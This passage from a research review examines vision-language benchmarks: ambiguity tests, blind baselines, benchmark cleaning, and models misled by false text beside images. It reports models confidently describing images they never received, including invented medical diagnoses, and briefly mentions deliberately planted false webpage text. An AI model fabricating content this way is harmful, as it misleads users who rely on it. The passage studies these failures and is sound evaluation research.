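Researchers studied structural ambiguity well before general vision-language models existed. In 2015, Yevgeni Berzak and colleagues filmed short videos for sentences such as "Sam approached the chair with a bag," which can mean that either Sam or the chair has the bag. Their system tracked people and objects and checked which reading fitted their movements. General vision-language models have since replaced such purpose-built systems, and most newer tests use still pictures.

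A 2023 SemEval competition on visual word sense disambiguation reversed the task by giving systems a short phrase, such as "andromeda tree", and asking them to choose the matching picture from ten. The word "tree" rules out the Andromeda galaxy, so the phrase is text-sufficient. The competition tested whether systems could match a word sense to a picture, which they must be able to do before they can use a picture to choose between senses.

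In *Can visual language models resolve textual ambiguity with visual cues?*, Chung, Lim and colleagues (2024) used pictures to settle the meaning of puns. They selected 1,000 English puns and found two pictures for each, one per meaning. Half of the puns use a single spelling with two meanings, and half play on words with different spellings. They discouraged pictures that contain the pun word or its meaning as printed text, because a model could read the answer.

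MUCAR didn't always avoid this problem. The Chinese word 杜鹃 can mean a cuckoo or an azalea, and the picture for the cuckoo consists of two lines from a classical poem that contain the word. To answer correctly, a model has to read the poem and realise that the 杜鹃 in it is singing, rather than recognise a bird in the picture.

### Sentences and pictures that are both unclear

MUCAR's last type has 372 questions in which the text and the picture are each ambiguous alone but clear together. In one example, a man says, "My wife and I met a couple on the boat." This could mean that the meeting took place on the boat or that only the other couple was on board. The picture shows an older and a younger couple, either with one couple on a riverbank and the other on a boat or with both on the deck of a ship. The text also gives the man's age, either 35 or 70, and the question is which woman is his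 wife.

In this example, the age may be enough to identify the wife. If each picture contains one couple of about the right age, the model can pick her out without working out who was on the boat. Such an item requires both the text and the picture, but it doesn't necessarily test whether the model uses the picture to resolve the ambiguous sentence.

Even so, no model answered more than 54.3% of the individual questions of this type correctly, and guessing between "left" and "right" would get 50%. The pair scores are low partly because the groups are larger. The boat example has four combinations of age and picture, and a guesser would get all four right one time in sixteen.

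Most of the pictures for this type come from *CODIS* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset built around ambiguous images. It pairs each picture and question with two different pieces of text. For example, a photograph of falling leaves was taken in the first half of the year if the location is Australia and in the second half if it is America. A photograph of a staircase may not show whether the photographer is going up or down without text specifying whether the greenery is above or below the camera.

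CODIS tests whether models can use text to resolve an ambiguous picture, the reverse of what most of the other tests do. It has 706 questions about 216 pictures. The table shows pair scores for people and three of the 14 models.

| What the text explains | People | GPT-4V | Gemini | mPLUG-Owl-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and orientation | 85.2% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 13.1% |
| Time and sequence | 90.9% | 28.4% | 29.5% | 9.5% |
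| Cultural background | 72.8% | 25.5% | 21.3% | 6.4% |
| Hidden properties of objects | 87.2% | 26.7% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Relationships between people | 89.6% | 51.9% | 34.6% | 19.2% |
| All | 86.2% | 32.3% | 26.1% | 11.9% |

A separate run without the text was unnecessary because a model that ignores the text gets the same input both times, so its pair score should be close to zero.

GPT-4V got only one question in a pair right far more often than people did. People scored 87.7% on single questions, only 1.5 points above their pair score, so they got exactly one answer right for 3% of the pairs and both wrong for about 11%. When people disagreed with the expected answers, they seemed to disagree about the whole item, perhaps because they didn't know a custom or the item was unclear. GPT-4V scored 56.9% on single questions, so it got exactly one answer right for 49% of the pairs. It often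 failed to change its answer when the text required it.

### What a speaker wants

A sentence can have a clear literal meaning and still leave open what the speaker wants. "Hey, this is a disaster!" may be a request to tidy a room, but only someone who can see the room would know. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,677 indirect requests. Of these, 1,144 were set in scenes from films and online videos, and 533 in frames from wearable cameras. GPT-4o drafted the requests and the answers, and people rated and filtered them.

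Each request has four possible interpretations. In one example, the correct one is that the speaker wants someone to move a car parked in front of a fire hydrant. One wrong interpretation takes the words literally, to mean that the speaker wants to play spot-the-difference. Another mentions a disabled parking space, which isn't in the picture. The last wrong interpretation fits the words but describes a different scene, with an unusually decorated motorcycle.

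The models received the request alone, with a short caption they had written, or with the picture. The table shows their accuracy on the film and online video scenes, where random guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Request alone | With its own caption | With the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 13.1% | 29.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.1% | 25.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 29.6% | 55.6% | 74.2% |
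| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2% | 62.4% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 69.5% | 65.1% |

Both small models did worse than chance without the picture, as one would expect if they tended to choose the literal answer. Part of their large gain from the picture therefore comes from avoiding that answer. GPT-4o and Gemini could often find the right answer, or at least rule out some wrong ones, from the words alone. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the items. Each request in VAGUE has only one picture, so there is no pair score, and the text-only results are the main evidence that the picture matters.

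Nam and colleagues also had people answer 400 of the questions. The table shows which answers they and three of the models chose.

| | Correct | Literal reading | Different scene | Object not in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 164 | 183 | 43 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 249 | 63 | 61 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 289 | 60 | 39 | 12 |
| People | 374 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The paper concludes that models perceive pictures but don't reason about them effectively. LLaVA-OneVision's errors fit this conclusion, since it chose the literal reading in 78% of them. GPT-4o's fit less well, because 58% involved the wrong scene or a missing object.

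Surprisingly, GPT-4o also did better with its own caption than with the picture, even though a caption can't correctly report anything that GPT-4o hadn't seen. Over all 1,677 requests, it made 282 errors about the scene or an object with the caption and 367 with the picture. The number of literal readings hardly differed (240 with the caption, 226 with the picture). Apparently, GPT-4o had recognised some relevant details but didn't use them when it answered directly from the picture.

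### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model may give the same answer for both pictures for any of three reasons. It may fail to detect the object that settles the meaning, detect the object but miss the sentence's second reading, or recognise both and still follow its text prior. A pair score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

The worked examples in MUCAR appear to include the second and third causes. The Chinese sentence 我家热得快炸了 usually means "My home is so hot it's about to explode," but 热得快 is also the name of an immersion heater, so the sentence can also mean that the heater has exploded. Given a picture of such a heater in a bucket of water, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the correct meaning when it answered without written reasoning. When it wrote out its reasoning, it described the heating rod and the steam, but then explained only the usual meaning and chose it.

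In the white flag example, InternVL correctly described a person holding up a white flag in a field. Its written reasoning included the literal reading but dismissed it because it wasn't the phrase's primary meaning. A prior learned from text seems to have outweighed the image. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and someone holding a white flag in a field could be surrendering.

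Other errors come from the questions themselves. For "The chicken is ready to eat," the question is what "the subject in the sentence" is going to eat. If the picture shows a cooked chicken, the expected answer is "chicken," although the chicken is the subject and isn't going to eat anything. For a cartoon chicken sitting at a table, the right answer is "chicken feed." InternVL correctly identified the cartoon chicken as about to eat, but answered "chicken."

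To separate the three causes, a researcher could put several questions to the model about each item it gets wrong.

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't see the object | Ask what the picture shows, or replace the picture with an accurate description written by a person | It describes the object wrongly, or answers correctly with the description |
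| It didn't notice the second reading | Ask for all the readings of the sentence, without a picture or answer options | It lists only one |
| It followed its text prior | Ask the original question without the picture | It passes the other two tests and gives the same wrong answer as before |

VAGUE's captions come close to the first test, but the models wrote them, so a caption can omit or misdescribe the crucial object. The second cause is harder to detect with multiple-choice questions than with a translation test, because only the multiple-choice options show the model the other reading.

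The third test needs options that force a choice between the readings. In a version of MUCAR with extra, confusing options, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 0% when the picture was removed. A model that chose its preferred reading would still be right about half the time, so a score of 0% suggests that LLaVA-OneVision chose neither reading or didn't give a valid answer. Wang, Kang and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the picture is essential, but we can't infer much about the text prior from this one.

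An experiment with different instructions provides some evidence that failing to notice the ambiguity contributes to models' errors. Wang, Kang and colleagues told GPT-4o to identify the ambiguity, then look for evidence and then answer. This raised its pair score on MUCAR from 32.4% to 44.9%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 28.6%. The same instructions raised its score from 36.3% to 42.5% on CODIS and from 72% to 84% on MMA. Since ordinary reasoning didn't help, the gain probably comes from looking for the ambiguity or the evidence, but the experiment doesn't show which.

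*MMPCBench* (2026) tests more directly whether models detect problems in a question. For its ambiguity items, a language model rewrites a clear question about a picture to make it unclear which object, how many objects or which part of the scene the question refers to. If a model answers without pointing out the ambiguity, it either failed to detect it or detected it and answered anyway.

MMA, MUCAR, VAGUE and CODIS tested models from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. The closest newer evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who adapted the sentence-level part of their translation test from MMA. Pictures helped Qwen3.5-27B most on this part, but each item has only one picture, so the results don't show how often the model would switch to the other reading if the picture changed.

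## How much of a visual benchmark can be answered without images

In VAGUE, GPT-4o picked the right interpretation for 46% of the film and video scenes from the request alone. The general benchmarks that companies use to compare vision-language models have a similar weakness. Most of their questions are incomplete without the picture, rather than ambiguous like "He is holding a bat." A blind baseline measures how well a model answers them when it receives no image.

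### Guessing the answer from the question

An early example is VQA, a dataset from 2015 with 614,000 questions about 204,000 photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% on them. The question writers could see the photograph, so they tended to ask about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

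To counter this, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph for every question. Workers saw 24 similar photographs and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. CoMMuTE later applied the same principle to translation.

The table shows the accuracy of three systems from that time and of a program that always answers "yes". The question-only model has nearly the same architecture as the simple image model below it.

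| System | Original training and test data | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Simple model with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| MCB, winner of a 2016 competition | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

On the original data, the simple model gained only 6 points from the photographs. The image models lost 6 to 7 points on the balanced test, which suggests that they had relied on the questions' wording. Training on balanced data helped, though the full balanced training set is also about twice as large as the original. Another model, HieCoAtt, answered both questions in a pair correctly 13.5% of the time after the original training and 17.7% after balanced training.

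The question-only model still scored 43% on the balanced data, partly because some questions had no useful pair. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24. It is hard, for example, to find a banana that isn't yellow. In about 9% of the pairs, the second photograph had the same answer as the first.

### Describing pictures that aren't there

Current models can write long answers, so a blind test shows both how often they are right and what they say about the missing picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, ten in each of 20 categories, and gave them to models without any pictures. When asked "What is the license plate number shown?", Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate with the number BYR 3342. For a question about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude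 Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers call such an answer a mirage if the model describes or relies on a picture it never received, without expressing uncertainty. All the models they tested, which also included Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The rates were lower in the companies' own chat interfaces, until the researchers added a line saying that the message had one attachment.

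GPT-5 judged the answers and was told to check only whether each one mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. Everything else counted as a mirage, so the figures may include a few general answers that describe no picture. Still, the examples leave little doubt that the behaviour is common, and it isn't new. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites OpenAI tests in which the company's older model o3 answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time.

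A model that answers without an image can cause harm when an upload fails. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without sending an image. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. The researchers falsely told the model that there was an attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which probably made refusals rarer.

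But a model that describes an image it wasn't given may still rely on the real image when it gets one. The two behaviours can also change separately. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that extra training lowered the rate of mirages on missing or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across 10 base models. The trained models no longer described blank images. Most of their remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan, and they sometimes refused to answer when the image was valid.

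### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. The prompt was the same both times and didn't mention that the images were missing. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Without images, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. Two of the six benchmarks use video. The researchers removed all the frames from those, so the result doesn't show whether a single frame would have been enough.

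MicroVQA, for example, is a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5 = 0.71.

This ratio includes lucky guesses in both conditions. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having five options, which would put chance at 20%, but *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) reports a random score of 22.0%, and some of its published examples have only four options. If all the questions have four or five options, a random score of 22.0% means that about 40% have four.

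Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, and a guess is right with probability *c*. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) · *c*, so

*k* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

For GPT-5.1, *k* is 28% without images and 51% with them, a ratio of (43.8 − 22.0) / (61.5 − 22.0) = 0.55. By this measure, the words alone account for a little over half of what the model can do on MicroVQA. Without subtracting 22.0 from each score, the ratio would be 71%.

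The table shows the same calculation for the nine cases where Asadi and colleagues give the exact number of correct answers without images. The assumed chance level is 20% for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
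|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
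| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Even after the correction, the blind baselines are high, especially for MMMU-Pro, whose makers had filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. But the table doesn't fully support one of the paper's main claims, that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and it scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points. The counts may come from a different run than the claim. The claim means little for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes/no questions, because random guessing would already score 50% and images can't add more than another 50 points.

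The uncorrected ratio can be misleading on CoMMuTE. A blind model scores 50%, so a model with 75% accuracy has a mirage score of 0.67. Subtracting chance from both accuracies reduces the ratio to zero.

### Older and newer models on the same questions

The high baseline without images on MicroVQA is surprising because Burgess and colleagues tried hard to prevent it. Twelve biologists wrote the questions and answers, which the researchers then turned into multiple-choice form. In a first version, where a language model invented the wrong options, GPT-4o scored 85.1% with images and 82.7% without. The researchers therefore built a program that has a language model answer each question without the image and explain how it chose its answer. The program then rewrites the question and the wrong options to block that strategy, and repeats the process until the model answers incorrectly.

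In the finished test, blind scores were much lower, but still at least twice chance. OpenAI's o1 scored 52.8% with images and 49.2% without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.0% when it saw only the answer options.

Images added 2 to 6 points to the scores of the seven models that Burgess and colleagues tested with and without them, but 18 to 37 points to the scores of the three newer models in the table above. The newer models' blind scores were no higher than those of the best older ones, which suggests that their progress on MicroVQA came from questions they could answer only with the image. If they had memorised the answers from the internet, their blind scores should have risen too. The two studies used different prompts, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

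### Imagining a picture and guessing

Burgess and colleagues had told the models to ignore any mention of an image and do their best. Asadi and colleagues think such instructions make a blind baseline too low. They repeated the blind test with GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, but told the model that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without these instructions in 23 subjects, better with them in 5 and equally well in 2.

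Their explanation is that the model has two ways of answering. When it treats the picture as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question's text. When it treats the picture as present, it answers as it would in an ordinary test and also uses patterns it can't state, such as regularities in how the benchmark's makers wrote the questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which fits this explanation, as one would expect such a rise if the model had learned something about that benchmark in training.

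The researchers call this explanation inferential, since they didn't look inside the model. Inventing a picture could also help a model guess, because describing the slide that would go with a question requires thinking of a typical case, which is often the right answer. A third possibility is that the score fell because the prompt also required the model to write down a reason for its choice. Testing the warning and the request for a reason separately would show which of them lowers the score. Whatever the cause, researchers measuring how much of a benchmark models can answer without images should also run it without a warning.

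### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On the private test set, the model scored higher than all the large multimodal models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

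The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took this as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". The benchmark is certainly flawed, because a test of reading X-rays shouldn't be passable without X-rays. The result is weaker evidence about the models that lost. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn which answers tend to go with which wording. The radiologists hadn't studied those questions, and the researchers don't show that the large models had. If the large models had used the same patterns as fully, they should have done at least as well.

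### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to clean existing benchmarks. Each model first answers every question without images. The researchers then remove any question that at least one model got right and test the models with images on the rest. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to remove, but they didn't use it. When they compared GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, they removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

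| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Many of the removed questions may have been good. If every question in MicroVQA required the image, all three models could only guess without it. Assuming they guessed independently, each question would have a 0.78³, or 47%, chance of being kept. The method would therefore remove more than half of the questions even though none were flawed, and using more models would remove even more.

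Luck seems to have played a large part in the real case as well. If the three models' correct blind answers on MicroVQA had been independent of one another, about 219 questions would have remained. If the models had all succeeded on the same easily guessed questions, more than 500 would have remained. The actual number was 240. Perhaps the wording of many questions lets a model rule out one or two options but not find the answer, and each model then picks differently from the rest. The models' correct answers overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where 514 and 428 questions remained, compared with about 354 and 251 under independence.

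By design, cleaning also leaves only questions that each model gets wrong without the images. A model that reads the answer from the picture 30% of the time and otherwise gives its blind answer would therefore score 30% on the cleaned set. If it ignored the pictures and repeated its blind answers, it would score 0%. On an ordinary test, some of those blind answers would be right.

This helps explain GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is 37 correct answers out of 240. Random guessing would give about 22%, or 20% if all the remaining questions had five options. The score is roughly two standard errors below chance, which suggests that the model favored particular wrong answers. This is likely given how the questions were selected. Some answers in the key may also be wrong, since a question with a wrong key is more likely to remain after the cleaning.

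Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores serve only to compare the models used in the cleaning. They warn against treating the scores as evidence that "real" visual understanding is only a fraction of what benchmarks suggest, which is how the University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* presents them. Even the comparison between models is uncertain, because the order changed on two benchmarks but the models that swapped places now differ by about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro.

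The MMMU-Pro results are good evidence that models use images. All three models got these 428 questions wrong without the images and answered 67% to 73% of them correctly with the images. They would have got some right on a second attempt without images, but are unlikely to have got so many right. This is consistent with Asadi and colleagues, who "do not claim that models never use images", only that current tests often can't distinguish using the image from skilful guessing.

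### Measuring text-only accuracy for each question

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five smaller models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each question eight times without the image, which makes it easier to tell luck from knowledge. Average text-only accuracy was highest on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, at 66.7%. It was 51.2% on MMMU, the university-level test that MMMU-Pro is based on.

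They removed a question only if more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes/no questions, so a single lucky answer couldn't eliminate a question. This step removed 9,465 questions, 40.7% of the total, a much smaller share than B-Clean removed from its three benchmarks. But the rule still discards questions where the picture shows what a model would guess from the text alone, such as a yellow banana, so the remaining questions over-represent pictures that contradict that guess.

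Yuan and colleagues then removed faulty questions and those that nearly all models could answer with the image. The concern about wrong answer keys was justified, since 27.8% of the 695 questions that none of 12 models ever got right turned out to be defective. On the final benchmark of 7,262 questions, 27 models scored an average of 20.3 points lower than on the full collection. The models' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.98, so the easy questions had raised scores a great deal without much affecting the order. Because of the other filters, one can't tell how much of the drop comes from questions that didn't need the image.

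Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, go further and estimate what each question requires. Models answer it with nothing, with only the image, with only the text and with both. If *p* stands for the probability of a correct answer in each case, two of the measures are

text-dominant = *p*(text) − max(*p*(image), *p*(nothing))

synergistic = *p*(both) − max(*p*(image), *p*(text)).

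One question might require finding the resting potential on a numbered graph of a nerve impulse. With invented probabilities of 25% for the image alone, 30% for the text alone and 85% for both, its synergistic score is 0.55. A question about the colour of a sidewalk, with grey as one of the options, might have probabilities of 90% for the text alone and 95% for both, so its synergistic score is only 0.05.

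These measures depend on which models answer the questions. If none of them can read graphs, the image will appear not to help with the nerve question. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the models' answers with a separate statistical estimate of how much of the relevant information is in the text, in the image or only in the two together. People labelled 3,000 questions from three benchmarks by what was needed to answer them: the text, the image, either one or both. The combined method matched these labels better than methods that used only one kind of evidence.

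The sidewalk question also shows why a correct blind answer doesn't make a question worthless. Burgess and colleagues give the example of asking what colour the grass in a picture is. "Green" is a good guess, but the grass may be brown, so one has to look to know. The picture is unnecessary if the question asks for the colour of "the green grass", or if the only other option is pink. A blind baseline counts a correct answer the same way in all these cases.

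### A benchmark with a low blind baseline

Benchmark designers can avoid high blind baselines. For *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,366 questions about Polish language and culture by hand, each meant to require its image. As they worked, they had language models answer the questions without the images, and rewrote or dropped those that the models got right. Removing the images from the finished test lowered the accuracy of six model configurations by between 32 and 48 percentage points. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell to between 48% and 54%, close to chance.

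| Model | With image | Without image | Ratio | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning | 71.5% | 31.8% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 27.9% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6% | 17.9% | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The blind baseline for the same questions thus varies considerably by model. Claude Sonnet 5 may have found fewer clues in the text or declined to answer more often, which counts as an error. A low blind score can therefore result from a model declining to answer, as well as from questions that are hard to answer without images.

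Kołos and colleagues also removed the questions and kept the images. The models still chose the correct option for 40% to 56% of the multiple-choice items. Random guessing would have scored below 1%, because the researchers rotated the options and counted an answer only if the model chose it in every rotation. Apparently, one option often fits the picture best whatever the question is. Such items require vision but hardly any language, so they would be poor tests of whether a model combines the two.

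### What the baseline leaves open about a model

If a model can answer many of a benchmark's questions without images, a good score isn't sufficient evidence that it used the images. Measuring how often it used them would require knowing which answers changed when the images were added. GPT-5.1 answered 456 MicroVQA questions correctly without images and about 641 with them, so it answered at least about 185 questions correctly only when it had the images. The true number may be higher, because the model may also have missed some questions with images that it had answered correctly without them.

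The cleaning results set an upper limit on how many questions went from wrong to right when GPT-5.1 had the image. Without images, it got 586 questions wrong. Of these, 240 were in the cleaned set, where it answered 37 correctly with images. If it answered all the other 346 correctly, the total would be 383. So between 18% and 37% of all questions went from wrong to right with the image, including some that may have changed by chance.

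This range leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the image. It may have used the image when it had one and guessed when it didn't. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that the output alone can't show whether a model relied on an image it was given. The study compares answers with and without the image and treats the result only as a proxy for that reliance.

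Asadi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the difference between accuracy with and without images. This difference is more informative than accuracy alone, but it can understate how much a model uses the images. A model that followed the image for every CoMMuTE sentence would score 100%, only 50 points above its accuracy without images, even though the image determined every answer. Testing each question with a second image that changes the correct answer would reveal how much the model relies on images. Goyal and colleagues collected such images for most of VQA, but for a question about a microscope slide, a biologist would have to find another slide that makes one of the other options correct.

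## When the image and the text disagree

Researchers can edit an image to change the correct answer instead of searching for a second image. For example, they can give a puma a fifth leg. A model that counts the legs will answer "five", and one that relies on prior knowledge of pumas will answer "four". Researchers can also leave the image unchanged and add a false sentence about it, much as Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott put mistakes into captions. In both cases, two sources support different answers, so the response shows which one the model followed.

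In a conflict test, either the image or the text is wrong, and the model has to choose which to follow. This differs from resolving an ambiguity in a translation test, where an image that contradicts one reading of the sentence still fits the other. A model that follows a false sentence may still use images well when the text is ambiguous.

A picture can conflict with text supplied with the question, the model's knowledge from training, or a statement in the model's own reasoning. Going against the picture is more reasonable in some of these cases than in others.

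### False text next to a picture

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked ten models 5,500 questions, each with a picture and a piece of text. The pictures were photographs, documents, mathematical problems and screenshots of webpages. For the first three kinds, GPT-4o wrote a true description that was enough to answer the question and a false one that led to a different answer. For the webpages, the text was the page's HTML, and the false version named the wrong brand, as a phishing site might. A sentence before the text warned the models that the text could contain errors.

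The table shows five models' accuracy with the picture alone and then with false text added.

| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Webpages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% → 28.7% | 53.6% → 10.0% | 35.8% → 19.7% | 78.6% → 55.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% → 49.3% | 74.0% → 38.4% | 44.9% → 32.9% | 87.4% → 41.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% → 50.8% | 90.5% → 57.5% | 55.4% → 28.9% | 89.7% → 86.5% |
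| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 70.8% | 85.0% → 73.6% | 58.9% → 41.2% | 88.7% → 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% → 68.2% | 87.0% → 84.6% | 56.3% → 49.3% | 90.2% → 90.2% |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B but hardly Claude Sonnet, which lost accuracy mainly in mathematics.

They also measured how often each model sided with the text. For this they used only questions that the model answered one way from the picture alone and another way from the text alone. If *p*text and *p*image are the shares of these questions on which its final answer matched the text or the picture, then

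text preference = *p*text / (*p*text + *p*image).

When photographs were shown with false text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text in 85.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Claude Sonnet did so in 9.6%. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in only 29% of such answers, but its accuracy fell by 35 points, so the false text probably also led to some answers that matched neither source.

Larger versions of LLaVA-NeXT followed false text less often, but the 34-billion-parameter version still did so 68% of the time. Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image instead of after it, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. The researchers tested the effect of order only on this model.

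Deng and colleagues suggest that models favor text because they train on far more pure text than text with pictures. They derive upper bounds on a model's expected error, and this imbalance makes the bound looser for multimodal data. But a looser bound doesn't prove that the error is larger. Even if it is, a model can make more errors with pictures without preferring text when the two disagree.

### When the text deserves trust

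Suppose a model reads the answer correctly from the picture with probability *r*, and the accompanying text is correct with probability *t*. If the two kinds of error are independent and the sources disagree, the odds that the text is right rather than the picture are

*t*(1 − *r*) : *r*(1 − *t*).

The text is more likely to be right than the model's reading of the image whenever *t* is greater than *r*. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answers 79.5% of the photograph questions correctly from the picture. If 95% of the texts it receives are true, the text will be right in about 83% of the disagreements where one of the two is right. Captions and users' descriptions are usually true, so a model with poor vision could do well by relying on them.

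In this experiment, though, each question had one true and one false description, so *t* was 50%, and the picture was the better source for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The model couldn't know the exact proportion, but the warning was a reason to be careful. It could also have compared the text with the picture and, if successful, would have followed true descriptions more often than false ones. Its text preference was 86.3% for true descriptions and 85.5% for false ones, so it apparently made no distinction.

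Telling models which source to use makes the task clear, but adding "Please focus on the image to answer the question" helped only a little. Training helped much more. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, which included pictures with true, false and irrelevant text, as well as questions without pictures. The table shows accuracy on the photograph questions.

| Model | Version | No added text | True text | False text |
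|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Original | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Told to focus on the image | – | 92.3% | 34.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Fine-tuned | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Original | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Told to focus on the image | – | 92.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Fine-tuned | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% |

Both fine-tuned models lost about 5 points of accuracy when the text was true, so fine-tuning improves overall accuracy only if false text is common enough. The threshold is about 10% of descriptions for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and about 15% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The case for training is stronger on webpages, where someone may have planted the false text on purpose. The benefit hardly carried over to mathematics for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, whose average accuracy across true, false and irrelevant text rose only from 41.0% to 41.6%.

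### Familiar things with unusual features

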